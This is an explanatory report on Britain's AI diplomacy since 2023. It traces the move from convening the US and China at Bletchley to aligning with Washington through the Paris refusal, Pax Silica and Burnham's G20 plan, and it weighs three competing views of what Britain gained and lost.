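# The United Kingdom's move from convening China to aligning with the United States on AI

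## Britain's AI diplomacy since 2023: institutions, governments and dates

Since 2023 the United Kingdom has tried to shape how governments deal with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mostly by organising international talks and building a state research body to test AI systems. In November 2023 it brought the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, to a summit at Bletchley Park. It then moved closer to Washington. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, and days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025, and in December it joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI and semiconductor supply chains that does not include China. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, hopes to use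 Britain's G20 presidency to reach an international agreement on AI safety, which would need both the United States and China, themselves G20 members.

### Frontier AI and the summit series

The talks concern "frontier" AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines this as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The set of frontier models therefore changes as AI advances. The governments that signed it were particularly worried that people would misuse such models, above all in cyber-attacks and biotechnology, and that humans would lose control of systems whose abilities nobody fully understands.

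Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand added its name in October 2024. It is a political text without the force of a treaty. The signatories set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write policies to match, each country under its own law. They also said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and a series of summits followed. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva. Britain has hosted or co-hosted only the first two. The theme changed with the host, from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi.

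The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific assessment that has continued since Britain's time as host ended. The UK government announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the chair, that it had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead an independent review of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. Experts from many countries now produce the review as the International AI Safety Report.

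### The AI Security Institute and the G20

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) during the Bletchley summit. It was the first body of its kind, and other governments soon set up their own. It changed its name to the AI Security Institute in 2025 and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff do research and develop and test safeguards. Agreements with the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI let them examine some models before release. AISI is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing anything. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also began as a "safety institute" and changed its name in 2025.

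AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026. Burnham broke up that department within days of taking office and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy also moved there, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and its members take turns holding the presidency for a year. The United States holds it in 2026, with the leaders due to meet on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). Britain takes over for 2027. It last held the presidency in 2009, when Gordon Brown used the post to contain the damage of the global financial crisis (Rogers, *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*,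 2026).

The British government chose whom to invite to the Bletchley summit, whereas a country chairing the G20 largely inherits the guest list. The G20 also differs in working by consensus, so a single objection from the United States or China can keep a sentence out of the final text.

### Why a state with few frontier laboratories hosts talks

Britain has AI companies but little control over frontier AI. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. Other British firms named in GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, such as the image-model maker Stability AI and the digital-avatar company Synthesia, work on narrower products. The frontier models and most of the computing power are in the United States. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advises ministers not to try to out-build the Americans or the Chinese, because money is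 short, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular.

A country in that position has to live with decisions that others make. For example, according to Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, the US government temporarily limited access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026, apparently at the White House's sole discretion, and European governments could do nothing about it.

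Hosting meetings lets Britain regain some influence at little expense, because the organiser can choose the subject, decide whom to invite and write the first draft. In 2023 Britain used this position to put frontier risks at the centre of the discussion, and it picked the scientist who would write the common assessment of them. A good technical institute also helps, because foreign officials have a reason to talk to people who have tested the models themselves. Chatham House credits AISI with giving Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) argues that the institute's value lies partly in keeping the country in touch with both the United States and China. Burnham evidently sees it as a diplomatic asset too, since he offered its expertise to other governments in November 2026.

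Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Sunak cared about AI personally and saw it as a way to build a legacy in a short time. His colleague Scott Bade said this kind of diplomacy was now Britain's niche in AI governance, and expected Sunak's successor to continue it with less fervour. Sunak's personal motives are compatible with the strategic explanation, because a policy he chose partly for himself could still suit the country's circumstances.

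### Convening and alignment

A state has convening capacity if it can get rival powers to attend talks it organises, sign the resulting documents, keep taking part and change their positions, which is much more than providing a venue.

Alignment is harder to define. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, counted more than 30 interpretations of the word in the academic literature and very few attempts to measure it by objective indicators. Wilkins (2019), in *Evolving Security Alignments of the Indo-Pacific*, reserves it for states that make a committed effort to coordinate their security strategies and that exclude outsiders. A broader standard is more useful for technology policy. Under this standard, a state aligns itself with another when it adopts the other's policy, or commits itself to the other's projects, in a way that third parties can see. The motive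 need not be established, because two governments may reject the same document for different reasons and others will still see that they did it together.

The commitment does not need legal force either. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (September 2025), Britain and the United States stated that they were creating no legally binding obligations, but the document is public and Beijing can read it. Pax Silica is a bloc, a group of states that coordinate their technology policy and leave out a rival. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists Britain among the seven original signatories of the bloc's declaration and counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

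Convening and alignment are not opposites by definition, so a step towards Washington need not set Britain back with Beijing. Wilkins, whose definition of alignment is the stricter one, allows that members of rival alignments can still cooperate, individually as well as in groups. An ally can also host its ally's rival, as Britain did in June 2025, when Chinese and American ministers held two days of trade talks in London at Lancaster House, a government mansion near Buckingham Palace. Britain's closeness to the United States did not keep China away, and may even have brought the meeting to London, since the Trump administration asked Britain to host, according to Sky News' *Diplomatic win for UK hosting US-China trade talks* (2025).

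Still, the London talks are weak evidence of Britain's ability to convene other governments. Africanews (2025) reported that the British government said it was providing the venue and logistics but had no part in the negotiations, although Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, met the heads of both delegations the day before. Unlike at Bletchley, Britain neither called the meeting nor set its agenda.

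### Four tests of convening capacity

Members do not always attend even established forums. The United States, the world's largest economy, boycotted the G20 summit in South Africa in 2025.

Who signs matters more here than how many sign. The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for the civil exploration of space, have wide support but do not include both sides of the main rivalry in space. NASA's *List of the Signatories by Date* (2024) lists Britain and the United States among the eight states that signed on the first day, 13 October 2020. Countries as varied as Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and India signed later. China and Russia, the other leading space powers, are not on the list.

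American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May 2025 and suspended most of their tariffs on each other for 90 days. Two weeks later, the Trump administration accused Beijing of breaking the agreement. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, estimated that the two sides wasted 30 of the 90 days on such disputes, and that President Trump and Xi Jinping had to speak by telephone before the next round could take place.

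There is some sign that both the US and China shifted their positions in the next round of talks, in London. Lawless and Moritsugu (2025), in *U.S. and China agree on framework to resolve trade dispute*, reported that China had signalled faster export licences for rare earths, minerals that carmakers and other industries need. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the US would ease export measures as the licences came through, but he did not say which ones. Cutler thought it would be unprecedented for the US to negotiate over its export controls.

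A convening state would most like to claim credit for changes in government positions like these, but they are also the hardest to attribute because governments shift for their own reasons. The concessions in London came from pressure that Washington and Beijing were putting on each other, and would count towards Britain's record only if British officials had helped bring them about. Attendance and signatures are easier to verify, but governments give up less by attending or signing.

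### Changes of government, and a chronology

Three prime ministers and two American presidents have held office since the Bletchley summit. Sunak, a Conservative, lost the July 2024 general election to Keir Starmer's Labour Party. Starmer's ministers were expected to announce a bill on the most powerful AI models that month, but they dropped it from the government's programme at the last minute. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025.

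Starmer announced his resignation in June 2026, and Burnham, also of Labour, succeeded him on 20 July, becoming the seventh prime minister since 2016 (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*). His plan for the G20 became public in September, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he was presenting Britain as an "honest broker". At the end of November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) places it at the top of Britain's G20 agenda.

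The table's date for the first Pax Silica summit comes from Digital Policy Alert's entry *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea… announced Pax Silica Declaration*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launches the AI Safety Institute |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain co-host the AI Seoul Summit |
| 5 July 2024 | Keir Starmer succeeds Rishi Sunak as prime minister |
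| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump succeeds Joe Biden as US president |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit: China signs the statement, Britain and the United States do not |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| 18 September 2025 | Britain and the United States sign the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers |
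| 12 December 2025 | The US State Department holds the first Pax Silica summit in Washington |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |
| 22 June 2026 | Starmer announces his resignation |
| 20 July 2026 | Andy Burnham succeeds Starmer as prime minister |
| 22 July 2026 | The Cabinet Office publishes details of AISI's move into the department |
| 22 September 2026 | Press reports describe Burnham's plan to broker an AI agreement through the G20 |
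| 30 November 2026 | Burnham proposes the Manchester Compact and announces a Cabinet committee on AI |

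## Three views of what Britain gained and lost

Observers mostly agree on the order of events since Bletchley but disagree about what Britain lost. Some critics think the government gave up a rare position when it sided with the United States in Paris, because few other countries had both China's signature and American trust. Peter Mandelson, Starmer's ambassador in Washington in 2025, argued for the closest possible partnership with the Americans because he saw China as a rival and AI as the technology that matters most. Burnham rejects the choice between these positions and presents Britain as both America's closest ally and a country that can bring Washington and Beijing into one agreement.

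Most of the people who take these positions were arguing about something narrower, such as public trust, investment or access to models. Each full argument therefore combines points from several people, and one important step comes from none of them.

### Britain gave up a role few others could fill

At Bletchley, Britain got both the United States and China to agree to a text about risks it had put on the agenda. In Paris fifteen months later, France and India won China's signature but not America's. The comparison slightly overstates Britain's achievement, because Trump had succeeded Biden three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration might have refused a British host too.

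Reputation also mattered, because a host that controls so little frontier AI has to persuade others that its judgement is worth having. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Andrew Dudfield, the fact-checking charity's head of AI, said that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI. He was concerned mainly with misinformation, and wanted ministers to act on false AI-generated material instead of letting technology companies decide how to define and label it. He did not mention relations with China. His point applies to diplomacy only if foreign governments judged Britain's credibility roughly as British campaigners did.

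Critics also have to show that Britain followed Washington rather than reaching the same decision independently. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI attributed Britain's refusal to sign the summit statement partly to "strategic alignment with the US" and partly to its existing preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's. They thought the British and American refusals were perhaps more significant than the statement. In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, written for the Mile End Institute at Queen Mary University of London, Critch and Luke assumed that Britain had followed the United States and linked the decision to the government's search for economic growth. Ministers cited national security and "global governance".

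The argument holds only if China noticed Britain's alignment with the United States and came to value Britain less as a go-between. Neither Full Fact nor the Oxford scholars said this had happened. Tasioulas and colleagues regretted a split among democracies. They welcomed the Paris statement's move away from the existential threats that dominated Bletchley, and they wanted democratic allies to agree on a common approach to regulation, partly to counter authoritarian governments' use of AI for surveillance and propaganda. Following their advice would have brought Britain closer to Paris and Brussels, but not necessarily to Beijing. Their comments strongly support the claim that Britain aligned itself with the United States, but are weak evidence that it lost a channel to China.

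A go-between is useful to China only if it sometimes disagrees with the United States, because otherwise Chinese officials may as well talk to the Americans. The Paris summit gave Britain an easy opportunity to disagree, because the summit's statement asked little of its signatories. By Full Fact's description, it committed them to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign it.

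But the role also depended on American trust, which signing without the United States might have damaged. A host that the White House resents cannot persuade it to take part. The European Union's experience suggests that signing would have done only modest harm. The European Commission signed in Paris, yet the EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, after France had at first opposed the move, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Signing did not exclude the EU permanently, but sixteen months passed before it joined, and Washington may expect more loyalty from London than from Brussels.

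People who doubt that the role was worth much are harder to answer. China signed in Paris without British help. In September 2026 it also joined the rest of the G20 in backing an American-led approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The Chinese government can evidently agree to a text with the Americans when the text suits it. Critics of the British decision can reply that caution about creating regulators requires little of any government, and that governments need a go-between when both sides would have to make concessions. However, the Bletchley agreement did not require such concessions either.

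Britain is no longer the only country trying to lead international efforts on AI. Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international control of AI on 21 September 2026, and more than 20 governments joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian news report. Getting governments like these to join is different from getting the United States and China to sign, so the appeal does not refute the claim that Britain's position was rare.

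### Siding with Washington was right

Mandelson made the fullest case for a technology alliance with the United States in *Renewing the Transatlantic Alliance*, a speech to the Atlantic Council in Washington in May 2025. His stated reason was that he feared nothing more than China winning the race for technological dominance. He considered China a far more formidable rival than the Soviet Union had been, because it is economically sophisticated, innovative and patient. On that premise, Britain has little to gain from neutrality, since it would give up influence over the United States, the side it wants to win, and could not count on getting anything from China in return.

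He also thought Britain had something to contribute. He said that Britain and the United States are the only Western countries with both outstanding universities and technology sectors worth a trillion dollars or more, and that AI should be the "spearpoint" of their collaboration. He recalled the Manhattan Project, in which British scientists joined the American effort to build the atomic bomb, and mentioned AUKUS, a partnership with the United States and Australia on nuclear-powered submarines and other military technology.

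Britain and America are less equal in AI than these precedents suggest. According to Peter Franklin in UnHerd (2026), a British opinion site, America produced 40 of the world's most important AI models in 2024, China 15 and the whole of Europe three. Combining forces would mostly give Britain access to American systems and America access to British researchers.

Light regulation was part of the offer. Mandelson wanted both governments to "unleash" AI and the sciences it could speed up, without excessive rules. In July 2025 he told journalists that Britain, free of EU law, could regulate technology in a "friendly way", according to Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025). He added that Britain cared about online harms and protecting children, subjects the two governments later quarrelled over.

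His language grew stronger in a 6 September lecture hosted by the Ditchley Foundation (2025), a charity concerned with transatlantic relations. He called the American partnership "indispensable to the functioning of our nation", according to The Independent, and warned against complacency about Trump's warmth towards Britain. Much of the lecture was about AI and China, according to The Stack's *Trump's UK visit next week to bring nuclear-for-AI news, Mandelson says*. The warning about complacency is in tension with the rest, because if the partnership is indispensable and Britain cannot take it for granted, the United States has considerable power over Britain, and a prudent government might want to reduce that power.

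Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, gave a reason based more on access than on rivalry. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, delivered three days after the Paris summit ended, he said that the government's research on AI risks was rooted in its partnerships with frontier AI companies, and he praised American firms for taking security seriously. An institute that examines models before their release needs the goodwill of the people who make them, most of whom work for American companies.

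Kyle also said that success depended on "the democratic world rallying together" to keep its lead in AI. This is close to an argument for a bloc, but milder than Mandelson's. Kyle did not name China as a threat, and he wanted AISI to test models from every country and Britain to share the results with its allies.

Burnham accepts Britain's security ties to the United States, which he has called Britain's "most important security and defence ally". According to *Burnham’s Makerfield Test*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, he will probably try to keep up cooperation with the Americans on nuclear deterrence, intelligence and conventional defence. A British prime minister who fell out with Washington over AI would put this cooperation at risk.

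All this makes a strong case that Britain needs the Americans, but not that it had to side with them in Paris. AISI agreed access with companies, while Paris was a matter between governments, and a company may care more about the quality of the institute's testing than about British diplomacy. The US government's goodwill is still worth having because it can evidently override the companies, as it did in 2026 when the White House placed temporary limits on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. But the White House imposed those limits even though Britain had by then spent eighteen months showing goodwill.

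The comparison with the Soviet Union also leaves open whether Britain should convene rivals. American presidents negotiated nuclear arms treaties with Moscow while regarding it as their main enemy. Someone who fears China as much as Mandelson does could want to keep it out of chip supply chains and still want to talk to it about accidents and loss of control.

The most damaging criticism is that closeness to the United States has not delivered what its supporters expected. Chatham House wrote in July 2026 that British governments had assumed the relationship would guarantee access to markets and frontier technology, intelligence-sharing, investment and a say in major decisions. By then the Technology Prosperity Deal, which ministers had presented alongside promises of £150 billion in investment, was reportedly on hold. The US Embassy had also warned that Britain's new ban on social media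 for under-16s would burden American firms. The think tank concluded that a strategy based only on closeness to Washington "looks less sensible with every passing day".

Supporters of the alliance have two replies. The first is that Chatham House concedes their main premise, because it accepts that American technology will remain essential and says that none of its proposals displaces the relationship. Mandelson himself wanted Britain to become "less dependent" on the United States in defence while remaining "inseparably linked" to it, and his followers could apply the same formula to AI. The second is that Washington would have treated a less friendly Britain worse. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence for the alliance because nobody can observe the alternative.

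### The dispute over a "US-centric" strategy

This argument became public in early July 2026, shortly before Burnham took office, when the *Financial Times* reported that his team planned to move Britain's AI strategy away from what it called a US-centric model. The team blamed Mandelson for that model. Dinnage, in *Why Andy Burnham fears the future*, quoted one member of the team calling Starmer's courtship of American technology firms a "geopolitical failure" that had missed its aims and put the government at odds with its own voters. The team also planned to ask who owned and ran Britain's data centres.

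The journalist Rowland Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the people around Burnham did not see AI as a priority in itself and thought the government was getting a lot right on it. They wanted to reduce dependence on the United States "in some way" but had not yet defined how.

Franklin, writing in UnHerd, asked where else Britain was supposed to turn. He wrote that the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's computing power and 75% of AI investment, and that the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controls most of the alternatives to the American giants. These figures are good evidence that Britain could not do everything itself, but weaker evidence against a government that wants to depend on the Americans somewhat less. Britain could reduce its dependence without ending it, for example if a British company owned a data centre full of American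 chips.

Dinnage's objection was about public services. His main example was Palantir, an American data company with a £330 million contract to link information across the National Health Service. He wrote that hospital trusts with the system have increased their use of operating theatres by around 12%, and he feared that Burnham would cancel the contract. If the figure is right, it is a good reason to keep buying the software, but it has little bearing on which declarations Britain should sign.

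Others thought Burnham's team was asking the right questions. Computer Weekly's open letter, *Dear Andy Burnham, a word about the government AI strategy*, asked for less deference to the big technology companies. The New Statesman's *The UK must not surrender to the inevitability of US tech* treated who owns AI and who benefits from it as more important than how Britain builds its capability.

Chatham House had the most developed answer to Franklin. It argued that middle powers, countries with far less weight than the United States or China but enough to matter together, could pool their demand and technology. It proposed common cloud standards within NATO, so that no ally would be locked in to a single supplier. It also wanted enough computing capacity in Britain to run critical AI services, and a shared set of technologies that would let middle powers pick "some battles" with both the United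 States and China. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help bring these countries together.

Even so, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, by the think tank's researchers Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), recommended alignment as one of four ways for a middle power to gain more control over AI. Another was specialising in one part of the supply chain. According to Brookings, an American think tank, so many governments end up in groups like Pax Silica because joining a framework organised by Washington is the default when middle powers have not built their own.

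China hardly came up in the dispute, except as the alternative supplier that Franklin warned against. The complaints Burnham's advisers made to the press were about American companies, British ownership and Labour voters. So the plan to leave a US-centric strategy was never really meant to recover the role Britain had played at Bletchley. A government that bought less American technology might look more independent to Chinese officials, but it would also have less to tell them about American models.

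### Britain can be ally and convener at once

Burnham did not cool relations with Washington after taking office. In September 2026, two months into the job, he spoke to reporters in New York just before his first meeting with Trump as prime minister. Stanciuc reported that he called Britain "uniquely positioned" to lead on AI because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China. He also said that AISI and other British expertise could enable the country to act as an "honest broker".

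He gave a longer list of connections in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Teknisk Ukeblad quoted him as saying that Britain was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU, and worked with China and with rising powers such as India and Brazil. Britain also sat on the Security Council and belonged to the Commonwealth and the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement. Carter (2026), in *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, summed up the pitch as Britain offering itself as a possible bridge.

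A list like this is evidence of access, but it does not show that any government would change its position because Britain asked. France could give a similar list, plus EU membership, and it could not get the United States to sign in Paris.

AISI is a better argument, because fewer countries have anything like it. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, in Burnham's first week. They noted that AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models, and that it had assembled more than 100 leading experts for the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 governments. They also saw diplomatic value in British companies working on specialised chips and AI for science, which could give Britain something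 to offer the United States and China in return for those countries' capabilities.

Cavanaugh and Singer's argument supports Burnham's. Burnham was asking both sides to trust Britain, whereas they would have Britain own things that both sides want, which would let it bargain without being neutral. The evidence is much firmer on the American side, where Anthropic's decision to give AISI access is a concrete sign of confidence. Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that British strengths had attracted Chinese as well as American companies, but the firm they named, Isomorphic Labs, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Chinese officials may value AISI because it knows American models so well, or they may distrust it because American companies can withdraw its access at any time.

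Starmer's government had already refused to choose between the United States and Europe. Mandelson, speaking as its ambassador, called for a deeper alliance with the United States and in the same speech welcomed Britain's new security partnership with Europe. He saw no conflict between the two. Burnham has extended this refusal to China, which Mandelson had described as the shared threat.

The prime minister also tried to make his proposal easy for Trump to accept. According to Stanciuc, he said he did not want to become a "doom-monger" and would assure the president of a measured approach. He pointed out that Trump had acknowledged some of the risks of AI, even though Trump had dismissed talk of an existential danger as a "HOAX". The United States is more likely to join an agreement that requires less of it, but such an agreement will also do less about the dangers that led Burnham to propose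 it.

In his speech, he announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). He gave no details. China is likely to doubt an offer to mediate from a government that announces a military-sounding partnership with the United States. Washington had doubts too. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

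Burnham's supporters could answer that a broker does not have to be neutral. In 1978 the United States brokered the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel although it was Israel's main backer. Its closeness to Israel was part of what made it useful to Egypt, whose leaders wanted a broker who could obtain Israeli concessions. By the same reasoning, Beijing might prefer a host with influence in Washington to an impartial one without any. Burnham was also careful about whom he treated as an adversary. When he announced a new centre against hostile information attacks, he named Russia but placed China among the countries Britain works with.

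The Camp David example only partly supports his argument. The United States could offer both parties large amounts of aid and could make trouble for either. Britain has no comparable leverage over the Trump administration, and its recent experience with the technology deal and access to models suggests that the United States has more influence over Britain than Britain has over it. If Chinese officials come to Britain expecting it to deliver American concessions, it will probably disappoint them.

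Burnham could pursue a more modest outcome. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI, 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, described an attempt to unite wealthy countries around common standards. London would have to deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from the large technology companies, all on a tight schedule. Such a coalition would resemble the middle-power cooperation that Chatham House recommends. It might do a lot of good, and the Manchester Compact could provide its text. But if the United States or China stayed out, Britain would have shown that it can lead other middle powers, which is a different claim from the one Burnham made in New York.

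### The facts on which the views depend

Some of the disagreement is about values. A person who fears Chinese dominance as much as Mandelson does may think a stronger alliance is worth the loss of a real diplomatic asset, and evidence about Bletchley will not change that. Five other points of disagreement are factual.

The critics' case against the alignment depends on China having done more before Paris than attend a summit and sign a general text. If Chinese officials and scientists kept working with Britain after the summit, the government had something substantial to lose. If they did not, Mandelson's side can say that the alliance lost Britain nothing in Beijing. Burnham's position would also be weaker, because he would be promising to build a relationship that he says Britain already has.

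The second question is whether Britain followed Washington in Paris. Other governments saw the two refuse together, which is enough to count as alignment, but Britain's reasons affect what to expect next. If British ministers had objections of their own, they might have refused under any American president, and they might disagree with this one on another occasion. Tasioulas and colleagues allowed for both explanations and did not say which weighed more.

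Britain's ability to convene China also depends on what it has agreed to. Joint research projects would leave it free to host anyone, but a commitment to exclude Chinese suppliers or researchers would give Beijing a specific grievance and limit what Britain could offer in a negotiation. The new defence partnership could be either kind of agreement.

All three views rely on guesses about Beijing. Critics assume that Chinese officials resent Britain's alignment, and Burnham assumes that they can tolerate it. Mandelson, Cavanaugh and Singer, and the Oxford scholars cite no Chinese official on the point. Beijing might object strongly to Pax Silica and still send a delegation to London. It might also consider Britain too small to matter in either role, in which case the critics and Burnham are both wrong about what Britain has to lose or offer.

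Whether both sides still come is the easiest of the five to check, at least in its simplest form. The United States and China both backed the G20's September principles on regulation, so they can still agree on a text. Those principles came from the United States and suited a White House that dislikes new regulators. But Burnham wants governments to accept human oversight and independent checks on the most advanced systems, and the US president has already told the UN that he rejects global control.

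## How far China took part in the summits Britain convened

China attended both AI summits that Britain hosted or co-hosted before the Paris summit. At Bletchley it signed a general declaration on frontier risks and agreed to support a scientific report, but did not join a plan for testing companies' models. At Seoul six months later it took part in the talks but signed none of the three texts that governments agreed there. By early 2025 Britain therefore had less cooperation with China to lose than it had seemed to have in November 2023.

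### The invitation

At first, Sunak does not seem to have intended to invite China. When he announced the summit in June 2023, his spokesman said it would gather "like-minded countries" but denied that Britain meant it as a counterweight to China and Russia, according to Manila Bulletin's *UK to host world's first AI summit*. At a House of Commons committee, MPs asked Sunak whether the summit would be open to all, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which includes China and Russia. He replied that any such body for AI was a long way off and that talking to "like-minded countries" was a sensible start, according to The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says*.

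Two senior Conservative MPs wanted Rishi Sunak to invite China to the summit. *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023) reported that Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the defence committee, compared AI to nuclear power and said rules would fail without "total buy-in from the start". Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted to learn more about Chinese capabilities and to seek common standards. In a discussion summarised in GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, several specialists said China was likely to be left out of talks at the OECD and the G7. They thought its AI policy might be open to outside influence only for a while, and that Beijing would later be more inclined to reject principles that Western states had begun writing without it. One participant disagreed and opposed an invitation.

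By September the government had changed its mind. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had visited Beijing at the end of August and said that isolating China would be a mistake. He now said that Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the field, according to Voice of America's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*.

Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a brief undated summary, reports resistance from Japan, the United States and the European Union to China's attendance. It names no official, so it is weak evidence of what any of the three thought, and all three still took part in the summit. The summary also mentions a possible compromise, close to what happened, in which Chinese officials would join policy discussions without a central part in the diplomatic events.

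Chinese state media knew that China might be invited to only part of the summit. Global Times cited a September report in the *Guardian* that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit for fear of spying, and called that fear unfounded. China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) had already objected to the idea. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Global Times that the summit might lose all significance if China stayed away, because Sunak wanted it to raise Britain's international standing.

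A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) defended the invitation in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted that the decision had not been easy. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing regards AI as an instrument of state control, that the concerns behind Huawei's removal from Britain's 5G network should have applied here too, and that nobody could reasonably expect China to keep to what it agreed, as Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought engaging with China made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, who usually favoured a tougher line on Beijing, called the invitation broadly good news. He saw a risk that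 China would find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he preferred not to shut it out before talks had begun.

The government answered its critics by separating safety from technology. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said that the summit would not deal with innovations in AI, which Britain would want to share only with its allies, according to City AM's *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for ‘safety of species’*. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities learns a good deal about what it can do. A government that will share its technology only with allies will therefore probably restrict the more serious safety work to them as well.

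### China's two days at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. The Mainstream's *China's Vice Science and Technology Minister Attends UK AI Security Summit* reported that foreign ministry officials came with him. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, as confirmed attendees. The delegation was broad, but Wu was less senior than the American representatives, who included Vice-President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

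Wu shared the stage with Raimondo at the opening session on 1 November. He said that China was willing to talk to all sides about regulation and to help build a global framework, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) reports that he also raised two points on which China and the United States disagreed. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China and which some people in the West had begun to question on safety grounds. He also said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security in Washington took as a reference to American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. The Commerce Department had tightened those restrictions two weeks earlier.

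Xi Jinping's government had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the Chinese delegates presented it at Bletchley, asked for developing countries to have more say, and spoke of a future international mechanism with "universal participation". Britain had chosen who came to Bletchley, so calling for universal participation was a polite way of preferring a different kind of forum. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentioned the Chinese initiative in a list of other international efforts.

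The rest of the first day was mostly roundtables of officials, companies and researchers. The UK government's published programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists four on risks, including misuse, sudden jumps in capability and loss of control, and four on what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. Xinhua reported that the Chinese delegation joined the discussions on safety.

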